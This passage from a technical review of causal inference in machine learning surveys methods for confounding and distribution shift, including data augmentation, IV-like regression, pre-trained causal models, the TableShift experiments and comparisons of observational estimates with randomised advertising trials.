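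*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) reports the same problem in neural networks. The synthetic data are points in the shape of a windmill. One binary variable, A, determines which blade a point lies on, and another, B, determines its distance from the hub. In the observational data B always equals A, while in the interventional data a coin flip sets B. The network has to predict A from the point's position. The blades are twisted, so distance from the hub is an easier clue than the blade.

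With 1% interventional data, ERM predicted A with 99.97% accuracy on observational data and 58.6% under intervention. Since A takes its more common value 60% of the time, always guessing that value would have done about as well under intervention. Drawing interventional records as often as observational ones raised accuracy under intervention to 68.7%, but lowered it to 93.2% on observational data.

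The paper's method, RepLIn, uses the fact that A and B are independent when a coin flip sets B. It penalises statistical dependence between the features the network uses to predict A and those it uses to predict B, but only on the interventional records. With resampling, it averaged 78.4% accuracy under intervention over five runs when 1% of the training data were interventional, compared with 71.8% for IRM and 60.2% for ERM. With 10%, the scores were 87.9%, 78.6% and 62.8%. Even when half of the training data were interventional, ERM reached only 76.9%.

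The gains were smaller in other experiments. In photographs of faces, sampled so that smiling and gender were linked, RepLIn reduced the relative loss of accuracy under intervention by 4 to 7 percentage points compared with resampled ERM. In a simulation with five variables, it raised accuracy on one task from 79.7% to 95.4% when half of the data were interventional. When 10% or less were interventional, it gave no consistent benefit and was often slightly worse than resampled ERM. Using RepLIn also requires knowing which records are interventional, which variable the experimenter set and what usually causes that variable.

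### Data augmentation as a mild intervention

Designers of image classifiers normally use data augmentation, such as rotating, cropping or recolouring training images while keeping their labels, to reduce overfitting. Akbar and colleagues show that it can also reduce confounding bias, provided the transformation leaves the outcome unchanged, so that f gives the same value before and after it.

The argument compares two datasets. In the first, a designer takes finished records and randomly transforms each input. In the second, something in the world transforms each input after its usual causes have acted but before it affects the outcome. Because the transformation does not change the value of f, both datasets have the same outcomes and the same joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. Training on augmented data is therefore equivalent to training on data from a mild intervention. The intervention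 is mild because the usual causes still influence the input, though they account for less of its variation.

The walking example shows what this can achieve. A model that received walking and a doctor's rating of health learned a slope of 5/3 on walking and 2/3 on the rating. The rating has no effect on fitness, so a designer may add noise to it. If the noise has variance g, the slopes become

(5 + 4g)/(3 + 2g) on walking and 2/(3 + 2g) on the rating.

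Suppose someone sets both inputs without regard to health, keeping their usual joint distribution. The causal risk is 7.67 without augmentation and 7.24 when g = 1, and it approaches 7 as g grows. The causal function has a risk of 5, so augmentation with large g removes about a quarter of the excess.

The slope on walking, however, moves from 1.67 to 2, further from the true effect of 1. The rating was a useful proxy for health, and once noise has degraded it, the model relies more on walking for its predictions. A designer who cares only about the effect of walking should therefore leave the rating unchanged.

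For linear models with normal noise and unlimited data, Akbar and colleagues prove that this kind of augmentation never raises the causal risk. The risk falls only if the transformation acts on spurious features. If the fitted model gives no weight to a feature, scrambling it changes nothing. Choosing a useful transformation may therefore take some knowledge of which features are spurious, although they also suggest using every transformation that leaves the outcome unchanged.

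### IV-like regression

The designer also knows which random transformation, G, each record received. G meets the conditions for an instrument, but it does not change the value of f, so it has no relation to the outcome. The instrument equation then has many solutions, including the true function and a function that predicts the same outcome for everyone.

Akbar and colleagues call such a variable "IV-like". Their method, IV-like regression, chooses among the solutions by adding the ordinary prediction error with a weight α:

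minimise E[(Y − E[h(X) | G])²] + α · E[(Y − h(X))²].

Here X is the augmented input. The first term penalises predictions that vary with the transformation, and the second keeps the model accurate. In the linear model, this has the same effect as multiplying the variance of the augmentation noise by 1 + 1/α. With α = 0.1, noise of variance 1 on the doctor's rating acts like noise of variance 11, and the causal risk falls from 7.24 to 7.01. Akbar and colleagues describe this as simulating the worst transformation within a certain range, and prove that with unlimited data the causal risk is never higher than with augmentation alone.

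### Three tests of augmentation

Akbar and colleagues kept each augmented dataset the same size as the original, so that any improvement could not come from having more examples.

Their first test was a linear simulation with 32 inputs and 2,048 samples. ERM's error rose with the strength of confounding. Augmentation reduced the error, and IV-like regression reduced it further. Using G as an ordinary instrument gave unstable results. IV-like regression had no significant advantage over plain augmentation when the added noise was very weak or very strong. Intermediate values of α worked best with finite data, although in theory small values are better with unlimited data.

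The augmentation in this simulation added noise in all 31 directions in which the true function is flat. Since there are 32 inputs, the outcome can change in only one other direction, so the designer had supplied the whole causal function except for one multiplier. The results were still similar when each of the 31 directions was included with a probability of only two thirds.

The second test used the optical device on which Janzing's penalties made almost no difference. A laptop screen shows three-by-three-pixel images, a webcam records them as the input, and a photodiode measures the outcome, a voltage. A hidden variable controls two small lamps, one shining on the webcam and the other on the photodiode. The researchers estimated the "true" function by regressing the voltage on the image and the hidden variable together, then dropping the hidden variable's contribution. The benchmark is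 therefore an estimate, and it assumes that the contributions of the image and the hidden variable are additive.

Each of the 12 datasets supplied 1,000 samples. On the same scale as before, the true function scores 0 and a model that predicts the same voltage for every image scores 0.5. The table gives average scores, which for IV-like regression come from the best of three ways of choosing α.

| Augmentation | ERM alone | Augmentation with ERM | Augmentation with IV-like regression |
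|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and flips | 0.827 | 0.617 | 0.619 |
| Shuffled pixels | 0.827 | 0.513 | 0.527 |
| Added noise | 0.827 | 0.707 | 0.639 |
| All of these | 0.823 | 0.513 | 0.509 |

Augmentation clearly improved on ERM. With standard errors of about 0.08, IV-like regression was never significantly better than augmentation, although Akbar and colleagues summarise it as doing better. Even the best average score was no better than 0.5, the score for assuming that the image has no effect on the voltage. Augmentation therefore removed much of ERM's error but did not produce a useful estimate of the effect.

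Several other methods did worse. IRM scored at least 0.95 with every augmentation, but its environments were groups of random transformations, which it was not designed for. Invariant causal prediction scored between 0.53 and 0.65. It predicts a constant when it selects no inputs, which may explain why two of its three scores were close to 0.5.

The third test used Colored MNIST, with small random changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position. None of these changes turns one colour into the other, but they make colour a less reliable predictor of the label. Plain augmentation performed substantially better than ERM, and IV-like regression with α chosen by cross-validation had the best overall score. Neither position nor hue affects a digit's label in this dataset, but a designer who did not already suspect colour might have no reason to vary it.

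### Better adjustment with pre-trained models

Researchers can also check confidence intervals when they know the true effect. About 95% of a method's 95% intervals should contain it. The share that actually do is called the coverage, and measuring it requires many datasets with the same known effect.

*Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to evaluate TabPFN and Mitra, two neural networks pre-trained on many synthetic tables. They take a new dataset as input and make predictions about it without further training. The study placed them inside doubly robust estimators, which, like double machine learning, combine a model of the outcome with a model of who receives the treatment. Such an estimator converges to the true effect if either model converges to the truth about what it models.

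In the first set of simulations, four independent confounders influenced a binary treatment and a continuous outcome, and the true effect was 6. In the simple design, the models received the confounders themselves, and it was correct to assume linear effects. In the complex design, the models received four nonlinear transformations of the confounders instead. The table gives results for 200 datasets of 1,200 cases each, and the models made predictions for cases outside the training set.

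| Model used for adjustment | Bias, simple | Coverage, simple | Bias, complex | Coverage, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and logistic regression | 0.9% | 96% | 30.2% | 5% |
| Flexible ensemble | 1.2% | 95% | 12.2% | 69% |
| TabPFN | 0.9% | 98% | 6.0% | 93% |
| Mitra | 1.1% | 96% | 3.2% | 94% |

In the complex design, the flexible ensemble performed best among the conventional methods. With 5,000 cases, TabPFN's bias in that design fell below 2%, while the ensembles' bias was still 8% to 10%. For the conventional methods, coverage tended to get worse with more data, because the intervals narrowed faster than the bias shrank.

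The pre-trained models had a weakness in small samples. With 200 cases and no sample splitting, TabPFN partly memorised who had been treated, and its coverage in the simple design fell to 66%. Splitting the sample largely fixed this.

A second set of simulations used real covariates from a study of pregnancies and generated treatments and outcomes under 44 designs. In the 35 designs where the researchers could estimate an average effect for the whole population, TabPFN's average bias was 0.8%, about half that of the next best method.

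The simulations also showed that a common check on adjustment, reweighting the treated and untreated groups and comparing their average covariates, can mislead. In the complex design, logistic regression balanced the transformed covariates well but left the real confounders unbalanced and the estimated effect badly biased. An analyst with real data could have compared only the transformed covariates, so the adjustment would have appeared to work.

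In all of these designs, the recorded covariates were enough to remove the confounding. The study therefore measures how well a model adjusts for confounders it is given, directly or in transformed form, and provides no evidence about omitted variables. If health were missing from the walking data, the 95% interval for 1,000 people would run from about 1.92 to 2.08, and more data would narrow it around the wrong slope.

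### Models pre-trained to output causal effects

TabPFN predicts outcomes, and the estimator around it uses those predictions to calculate the causal effect. Other networks estimate the effect directly. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) explains how developers train them. A program generates a random structural causal model, draws observational data from it, and then simulates an intervention. The network is trained to predict the result of the intervention from the observational data alone. After training on a great many such models, it can estimate the effect for a new dataset in a single pass.

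The causal models that developers generate for training determine which assumption about hidden confounding is built into the network. CausalPFN is trained only on models in which adjusting for the recorded covariates removes all confounding, so its estimates for every new dataset rely on there being no hidden confounder. CausalFM consists of three networks. One relies on the same assumption as CausalPFN, another on a valid instrument, and the third on a "front door", a recorded variable that carries the treatment's whole effect and meets certain other conditions. The user has to choose the network whose assumption holds for their data.

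Some of the causal models that generate Do-PFN's training data have hidden confounders. Its answer is meant to become more uncertain when several effects could explain the same data, and more records cannot remove that uncertainty. Suppose it had been trained only on the four indistinguishable explanations of the walking data given earlier, with effects of 0, 1, 2 and 3, each appearing equally often. An ideal network would assign each effect a probability of one quarter, giving an average effect of 1.5, whether it saw data on a hundred people or a hundred million. That average would come entirely from how often the developers generated each explanation.

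Stith and colleagues compare the three systems on data derived from a well-known study of job training. The benchmark generates outcomes from the recorded covariates alone, so there is no hidden confounding. They note that CausalPFN outperforms Do-PFN in such settings partly because it makes the narrower assumption that hidden confounding is absent. Since that assumption always holds in this benchmark, the results do not show how much error it would cause on data where it is false.

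### The designer's choices

A single failure on a constructed dataset, where the conditions are known, is enough to refute a general guarantee about a method. Constructed datasets can also show whether a method works when its assumptions hold, how much data it needs, and whether its intervals contain the true effect at the stated rate. Researchers can rarely answer these questions using records for which the true effect is unknown.

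A simulation cannot show how well the method will work on other data, because its designer chose the confounder, its strength and its sign. A researcher who simulated only the original walking example would find a ridge penalty that recovers the true effect exactly, and might conclude that ridge corrects for confounding. In the version where the confounder makes the effect look smaller than it is, any positive penalty makes the estimate worse, although the records look the same.

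Varying the strength of the confounder, as Fokoué did, at least shows where a method starts to fail. The optical device is a more demanding test than most simulations because physics determined how the lamps affected the webcam and the photodiode, but someone still chose to install two lamps and connect them to the same hidden variable. No constructed dataset can show how often real datasets contain a hidden cause that strong.

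## Prediction tasks across real populations

Researchers can't score a model against the true effects when they use real census returns and hospital records, but they can train it on one population and count its correct predictions in another, such as a different region, school or group of patients. If causal relations carry over to new populations better than other relations do, a model built on causes should lose less accuracy in the second population.

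In an early test of this kind, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) with two others, assembled DomainBed in 2020. They used this collection of image datasets, each covering several settings, to compare ERM with methods designed for new settings, including IRM and risk extrapolation. No method systematically beat ERM. In 2023 Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt found much the same for tabular data, using a collection of tasks called TableShift.

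IRM may perform poorly because it fails to find the causes, so a poor result doesn't show whether causes make better inputs. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, therefore chose the causes by hand.

### Sorting the inputs

Their study covers 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks, 14 of them from TableShift. The tasks include predicting whether a patient will die in hospital, whether a person voted and whether a household receives food stamps. Each task has several domains, the usual word in this literature for environments. In the income task, for example, the models train on data from other parts of the United States and are tested on data from New England.

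Using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner, Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs of each task into groups:

- Causal inputs almost certainly affect the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects them.
- Arguably causal inputs include all the causal ones, plus any that may also be effects of the outcome and any that plausibly affect it.
- Anticausal inputs are almost certainly effects of the outcome, and it is hard to argue that they influence it.

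The diabetes task has 25 inputs from a health survey, and its domains are racial groups. Only four inputs count as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Marital status is included because research has linked marital stress to diabetes. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and strokes are anticausal, because diabetes makes them more likely. Having health insurance is also anticausal, because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured.

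Many of the other inputs could be both causes and effects of diabetes. Obesity raises the risk, but insulin treatment can also make patients gain weight. A poor diet raises the risk too, but a diagnosis can lead people to eat better. A survey might therefore find that people with diabetes eat more vegetables than people without it, and a model trained on it would then predict a higher risk for people who eat more vegetables. Nastl and Hardt place weight, diet, exercise, alcohol, current smoking and mental health in their arguably causal group of 17 inputs.

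The strictly causal groups of inputs are small. For predicting income, the group consists of age, sex, race and place of birth, out of 23 inputs. For predicting deaths in hospital, it has five inputs out of 7,491.

### Accuracy in the new domains

For each group of inputs, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 to 23 kinds of model with 50 settings each, and chose the settings by accuracy in the training domains. In all 16 tasks, models that received every input were the most accurate, within the margin of error, both in the training domains and in the new one. Models with the arguably causal inputs came second, and those with only the causal inputs came last. In seven tasks, models with only the causal inputs did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone.

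In seven tasks, models given all inputs also lost significantly less accuracy than models given only causal inputs when moved to a new population. The causal inputs led to a smaller loss in only one task, deaths in hospital, and only because the model predicted the most common outcome for everyone.

The models' advantage over a constant guess varies widely between tasks. In the income task, models with all inputs were right about 80% of the time in New England, compared with about 60% for a constant guess. In the diabetes task, the best model and a constant guess were only about one percentage point apart, because most people in the survey do not have diabetes. The overall findings also held for balanced accuracy, which gives both answers equal weight.

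Five tasks had anticausal inputs. Models given only these inputs did no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding these inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. One likely reason is that an input affects accuracy only if it changes the predicted answer. If high blood pressure raises the chance of diabetes from 10% to 25%, the best guess is still "no", but combined with other inputs it may raise the chance above 50%.

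Methods that search for causes automatically did not help the causal approach. IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods did not improve on standard models trained on the arguably causal inputs in any of the eight tasks with enough training domains to run them. Invariant causal prediction returned a cause in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, an older method that infers a causal graph from statistical independences, returned causes in four of 14. The causes it returned for unemployment included the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is surely an effect.

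Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that they probably misclassified some inputs. To see whether this affected their results, they removed causal inputs one at a time, added single inputs to the arguably causal group, and drew 500 random subsets of the inputs for each of 14 tasks. With one exception, no subset did significantly better in the new domain than the full set.

The exception was ASSISTments, where the task was to predict whether a pupil would solve a problem in an online learning program at the first attempt. Every subset of features that predicted better than the full set left out the skill that the problem tests, such as rounding. The skill is about as clear a cause as any in the study, and Nastl and Hardt couldn't explain why omitting it helped. Perhaps schools teach the skills at different times, so a problem that is easy in one school is hard in another.

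### Were the chosen causes stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that many of the inputs chosen as causes had an unstable relation to the outcome. For the three datasets with the largest gaps between causal and full models, they used plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix that show the change between domains for each input. Race and place of birth had some of the largest changes in the income data, as did age and difficulties with memory or sight in the public health insurance data. Many non-causal inputs showed hardly any change.

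Because a causal mechanism should stay the same across domains, Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the chosen inputs either were not the true causes or shared hidden causes with the outcome. In their view, the study shows that the assumptions behind causal prediction fail on these datasets, but not how well causal prediction works when those assumptions hold.

Another reason to expect instability is that the theory concerns the complete set of direct causes, whereas age affects income largely through people's jobs and working hours. If 50-year-olds in New England have different jobs from 50-year-olds elsewhere, the relation between age and income will differ there, even if employers everywhere pay the same wage for the same work.

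Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation with the equation

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal input, r is a set of non-causal inputs and s is 1 in training. If the noise and the term b·r each have variance 1 and x is independent of both, a model with only x has a risk of 2 in any domain where s is 1 or −1. A model with all inputs has a risk of 1 if s stays at 1 and a risk of 5 if s flips to −1. Their simulation had the same pattern. As written, though, the equation uses r to produce y, so r behaves like a cause whose effect reverses. The simulation demonstrates the danger of unstable inputs, whether or not they are causes.

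The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Nastl and Hardt state that their findings don't contradict the theory, and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. The theorem on worst-case risk assumes a fixed mechanism and hidden causes with a fixed distribution. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal inputs gave better predictions only after a strong shift. They also note that social scientists rarely expect effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee, but much less in California.

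Nastl and Hardt also suggest why using every input might work so well. If one domain is a reweighted version of another, with more old people and fewer young ones, for example, the best prediction for each kind of person is the same in both, so a model close to the best in the first domain will be close to the best in the second. This requires the weights to depend only on the recorded inputs. If the second domain also has more sick people among those with the same recorded inputs, the best prediction can change.

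Given the objection of Machlanski and colleagues, it makes sense to check whether inputs are stable before relying on them. Two recent methods use causal ideas in roughly this way, and both report gains on real tabular data. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) searches for sets of inputs that give a low average loss and little variation in loss between environments, and reports better predictions in new environments than competing methods. *CAFE* (2026) builds new columns from existing ones, using an estimated causal structure as a loose guide. It kept 91% to 95% of its original performance when the test moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. A rival method guided by correlations did worse than the raw columns in two of these three moves. These results don't justify discarding every input that is not a cause, because both methods choose from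 all the inputs and can select ones that are not causes.

### Hidden confounding shift

Unrecorded causes may explain why the full set of inputs does so well. When a hidden confounder becomes more common, the relation between X and Y can change even though every causal mechanism stays the same. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of change, called a hidden confounding shift.

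The walking example shows how it favours non-causal inputs. Suppose a model trained in one city moves to another where average health is μ instead of 0, and everything else is the same. The table gives the risk of three predictors:

| Predictor | Risk in the new city | If μ = 0 | If μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal function, X | 5 + 4μ² | 5 | 21 |
| ERM on walking, 2X | 3 + μ² | 3 | 7 |
| ERM on walking and a doctor's rating of health | 2.33 + 0.44μ² | 2.33 | 4.11 |

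The doctor's rating, like the pond's level on the farm, has no effect on the outcome, but including it makes the model more accurate and less sensitive to the move to a new domain. If real datasets work like this, a model restricted to causes will perform worse in new domains.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, propose this explanation for Nastl and Hardt's results. In one of their simulations, the outcome is X − 2U plus noise, where U is a hidden confounder that also raises X and has a different average in each environment. The error in new environments fell as they added more proxies for U, up to a total of 20.

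Their theory uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Let E be the environment, Φ the features a model computes from its inputs, and Ŷ its prediction. Then

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y | E) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | Φ) − I(Φ; Y | Ŷ).

The left side is the information the prediction carries about the outcome. The first term on the right is what the features reveal about the outcome within each environment. The second, called label shift, measures how much the outcome's frequency varies between environments. The third, concept shift, is what the environment would still reveal about the outcome to someone who already knew the features. The last is information in the features that the prediction fails to use. (Reddy and colleagues average this equation with an equivalent one.)

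They then argue that under hidden confounding the two middle terms cancel if either the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs. A good model would then only have to predict well within each environment and waste little of the information in its features. This would favour learning a separate relation for each environment over using IRM to find one that holds in all of them.

Concept shift and label shift do not always cancel. The proof that they do combines two inequalities, one implying that the difference between the terms is at least zero and the other that it is at most zero, but both can hold only when the terms are equal. In the variant of the walking example where health is the only cause of walking, a person's health can be inferred exactly from their walking, so knowing their city adds nothing and the concept shift is zero. Average fitness still differs between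 cities, however, so the label shift is not zero. Reddy and colleagues found that the terms roughly cancelled for the models they trained, so the shorter formula is a useful approximation on those datasets.

### What the measurements show

The theory was tested on eight TableShift datasets: food stamps, income, unemployment, public health insurance, diabetes, high blood pressure, hospital readmission and ASSISTments. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with results for new domains in the last three columns. XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and group DRO minimises the loss in the worst training group.

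| Method | Training domains, all inputs | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 83.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 78.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 71.2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 59.7 | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Every method did better with all inputs than with the causal ones alone. Adding inputs beyond the arguably causal ones made little difference, and for three of the five methods it slightly reduced accuracy in new domains. Most of the improvement therefore came from inputs that may well be causes.

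The gap of 12 points between XGBoost and IRM probably exaggerates the weakness of looking for stable relations, because each method's figure is an average over five random settings, without tuning. In a tuned comparison on five datasets, IRM still reached 65.5% accuracy in new domains, against 80.9% for an ordinary neural network, but some of its runs had clearly failed. On diabetes its accuracy averaged 43%, with a standard deviation of 32 points between random starts, although answering "no" for everyone would be right more than 80% of the time. On three other datasets all five starts had the same accuracy to two decimal places, as they would if IRM gave everyone the same answer.

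Reddy and colleagues also estimated how much the datasets shift between environments. They found that the inputs, the outcome and the relation between them all change, and took this as evidence of hidden confounding. But their figures for the change in the relation, called concept shift, can't be right. On seven of the eight datasets they lie between 1.88 and 2.13 bits, although a yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit of information, so concept shift can't exceed one bit. The four quantities they measured must also satisfy an identity, which puts concept shift between 0.02 and 0.42 bits if the other three are correct. The relation therefore probably does shift, but much less than they report.

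Even with accurate figures, we could not tell what caused the shift. Suppose fitness also depends on a city's altitude, which has no effect on how much people walk. The relation between walking and fitness will then differ between cities without any confounder. The rule that determines the outcome may also change, as with food stamps, where each state has its own eligibility rules and a household eligible in one state can be ineligible in another.

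As further support, Reddy and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to list possible hidden confounders for each dataset. For food stamps, it listed local economic conditions, state welfare policies and attitudes to public assistance. These are sensible suggestions, but GPT-4o would probably have produced some for any dataset when asked for confounders. The evidence is consistent with hidden confounding but doesn't demonstrate it. A stronger test would be to measure a suspected confounder, show that it affects both the inputs and the outcome, and check whether the relation between inputs and outcome becomes more stable once the confounder is included in the model.

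*Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, offers a more specific possible explanation for XGBoost's success. It argues that boosting, the technique behind XGBoost, implicitly sorts cases into groups within which the relation to the outcome is stable. Boosting could then fit a different relation in each group without knowing which environment a case came from.

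### Which inputs a predictor needs

Even without any shift, a model restricted to the outcome's causes discards useful information. The outcome's Markov boundary is the set of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Under standard assumptions, once a model has these inputs, no other recorded input can improve its predictions. For an infection, the boundary might include exposure to the virus, fever and any drug that lowers fever. The drug has no effect on the infection, but a temperature of 37.5°C is stronger evidence of infection in a patient who has just taken it.

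In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) restricted models to the inputs in the true Markov boundary on 3,450 simulated tasks, each with 40 to 1,000 inputs and 1,000 records. This reduced the median error by 35% for ridge regression, 24% for a neural network and 12% for TabPFN, the pre-trained network. The reduction was only 4% for XGBoost and 2% for the lasso, which already ignore most irrelevant inputs.

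Extra inputs increase the risk because each one adds a coefficient to estimate. With 1,000 records, noise of variance 1 and ordinary least squares, 200 inputs add about 0.25 to the risk and 20 inputs add about 0.02. This increase shrinks with more records. Leaving out a member of the boundary reduces accuracy in a way that more data cannot fix, so it is usually safer to include too many inputs than too few.

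In practice, the boundary has to be estimated, and estimation often fails. One well-known algorithm finished fewer than a tenth of the tasks with 80 inputs and none with 100. On tasks with 200 inputs, the most reliable algorithm improved ridge regression 99% of the time and XGBoost 78%, but TabPFN only 37%. The estimated boundaries tended to leave out true members, which is a worse error than including non-members.

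These simulations used the same causal graph to produce the training and test data, so they don't test a move to a new population. But they help explain why the full set of inputs did so well in Nastl and Hardt's study. Many of the best models there were probably good at ignoring columns they didn't need. When a confounder is missing from the records, its proxies also become useful, and a model with every column is the most likely to have them.

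### Moving to a new city and changing what people do

Suppose the designer of the walking model trains it on many cities that differ in average health, and adds the average amount of walking in each city as an input. ERM then learns to predict

fitness = 2 × (the person's walking) + (the city's average walking).

This predictor has a risk of 3 in every city, however healthy its people are, and no other predictor based on walking can do better. It would pass any test like the ones Nastl and Hardt ran.

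Now a city launches a campaign that gets everyone to walk one unit more. Each person's walking and the city's average both rise by one, so the model predicts that fitness will rise by 3, but it will rise by 1. The model without the city's average predicts a rise of 2. Only the causal function, which had the highest risk in the table of new cities, correctly predicts a rise of 1.

Testing a model in a new population leaves the confounding in place, whereas a campaign, a price set by a manager or a prescription changes the input without changing the confounder. A clinic deciding whom to screen for diabetes can reasonably use all 25 inputs, including health insurance, if the model has proved accurate among similar patients. The clinic can't use the same model to work out how to prevent diabetes, because cancelling people's insurance would not protect them from the disease.

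## Comparisons with randomised experiments, and bounds on hidden confounding

Researchers can use randomised trials to test methods that estimate effects from observational data. They set aside the trial's control group, estimate the effect from the remaining observational data, and compare the estimate with the trial's result. This tests the methods on confounding that occurs in real data, rather than confounding designed for a simulation.

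The design comes from LaLonde's *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986). He used the trial of the National Supported Work Demonstration, an American employment programme that chose its participants by lottery, to calculate how much the programme raised their earnings. He then replaced the control group with people from national surveys and applied the methods economists of the time would have used. According to *Labour by Design* (2022), the estimates varied widely with the method and the comparison group. The standard statistical checks did not help identify the estimates closest to the trial's result, so an economist without the trial could not have known which to believe.

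LaLonde's comparison groups were part of the difficulty, because the programme served disadvantaged workers without basic job skills and most people in a national survey had no need for it. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) reviews nearly four decades of such studies and concludes, less pessimistically than LaLonde, that methods without randomisation sometimes reproduce the trial's result and that researchers now have better tools for judging when they are likely to.

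### Advertising on Facebook

Online advertising should be an easier case, because the platform has detailed records and can draw the comparison group from the advert's target audience. When an advertiser runs a trial on Facebook, the platform randomly assigns each user in that audience to a test or control group. The advert competes for space in both groups, but when it wins in the control group, the user sees the runner-up instead. Some users in the test group never see the advert, so the researchers use the random assignment as an instrument to estimate the advert's effect on those who do.

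*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2019) used 15 American experiments with 500 million user records and 1.6 billion advert displays. To imitate an advertiser who has not run a trial, it discarded the control group and compared the people in the test group who saw the advert with those who did not. This comparison often failed to reproduce the experimental results, even with adjustment for extensive information about the users' characteristics and behaviour.

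Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the comparison on 663 experiments with about 7.9 billion user records. They had more than 5,000 features for each user, including age, number of friends, interests, past purchases and Facebook's estimate of how likely the user was to respond to the advert. They tried two methods, both using deep neural networks for prediction. Double machine learning adjusts for the features by predicting both the exposure and the outcome. The other method, a form of matching, estimates each user's probability of seeing the advert, sorts users into 100 groups with similar probabilities, and compares exposed and unexposed users within each group.

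The table gives the results as lifts. If 1% of exposed users would have bought the product anyway and 1.05% did buy it, the lift is 5%. The last two columns give the median size of the error in percentage points. These median errors can exceed the gap between the median lifts because the errors varied widely between campaigns and went in both directions.

| Outcome | Median lift in trial | Double machine learning | Matching | Median error, double machine learning | Median error, matching |
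|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% | 115 | 128 |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% | 103 | 152 |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% | 57 | 56 |

An advertiser who relied on double machine learning would typically have overestimated the effectiveness of its adverts by a factor of three to five. Across 1,673 combinations of experiment and outcome, estimates from double machine learning differed significantly from the experimental results in 75% of cases, and estimates from matching differed significantly in 89%.

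Each method still came closer to the trial than the raw comparison of exposed and unexposed users did in about four fifths of cases or more. Double machine learning removed at least half of the raw comparison's error in more than half of the cases, and matching did so in about 40%, but double machine learning also increased the error slightly more often than matching did. For late steps such as buying, matching had the smaller relative error in the half of the cases where the trial found the weakest effects, and double machine learning did in the other half.

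Both methods did better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already visited the advertiser's site. They also did better when few people would have bought the product without the advert, because there is then little difference between the groups to correct. Large test groups and a large share of unexposed users also helped. Errors remained high even under these conditions.

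The trials also have sampling error. A quarter of them had less than a 50% chance of detecting a lift of 10%. Relative error is the error divided by the lift, so it can be very large when the lift is close to zero. Gordon and colleagues report median relative errors of roughly 500% to 900%, which are probably less informative than the errors in percentage points. But sampling error in the trials would not explain why both methods usually overestimated the effect.

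### How the platform's own model creates the confounding

Facebook holds an auction each time it has space for an advert. It ranks the adverts by the advertiser's bid, the advert's quality, and a model's estimate of the probability that this user will do what the advertiser wants. The people who see an advert for running shoes therefore often had a high estimated probability of buying them, and some would have bought them anyway. Facebook also holds more auctions for frequent visitors, who tend to be more active online generally and so buy more whether or not they see the advert.

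If the model's prediction were the only link between a user's interest in shoes and the advert, a record of it would be enough to block that path, as a record of the doctor's advice to rest would be in the walking example. Gordon and colleagues had a prediction for each user, but only from the first time the auction considered that user for the campaign. The model kept updating its predictions during the campaigns, which ran for a median of 30 days. Someone who took up running in the second week would have become more likely both to see the advert and to buy the shoes, but their stored prediction would have stayed the same.

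A complete record would have to show, for every auction, whether the advert entered, how likely it was to win, and whether it then appeared on the screen. Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant figures. Gordon and colleagues call the failure more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Storing this much data would cost more than running a trial, and they doubt that any platform could justify the cost only to measure adverts.

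### How much bias a hidden confounder can cause

Analysts who cannot run a trial can still ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn their conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, derive a general bound that works with any machine learning method:

bias² ≤ S² × C_Y² × C_D²

For an input with the same effect on everyone, the terms are as follows:

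- S² is the variance of the outcome that the model leaves unexplained, divided by the variance of the input that the recorded covariates leave unexplained.
- C_Y² is the share of that unexplained variance of the outcome that the hidden confounder would account for.
- C_D² is R/(1 − R), where R is the share of the unexplained variance of the input that the confounder would account for.

In the walking example, the fitted model leaves a variance of 3 in fitness unexplained. There are no covariates, so all of the variance in walking, 2, is also unexplained, and S² is 3/2. Among people who walk the same amount, differences in health account for 2 of the remaining 3 units of variance in fitness, so C_Y² is 2/3. Health accounts for half of the variance in walking, so C_D² is 1. The product of these three quantities is 1, so the bias can be at most 1, which is its actual value here.

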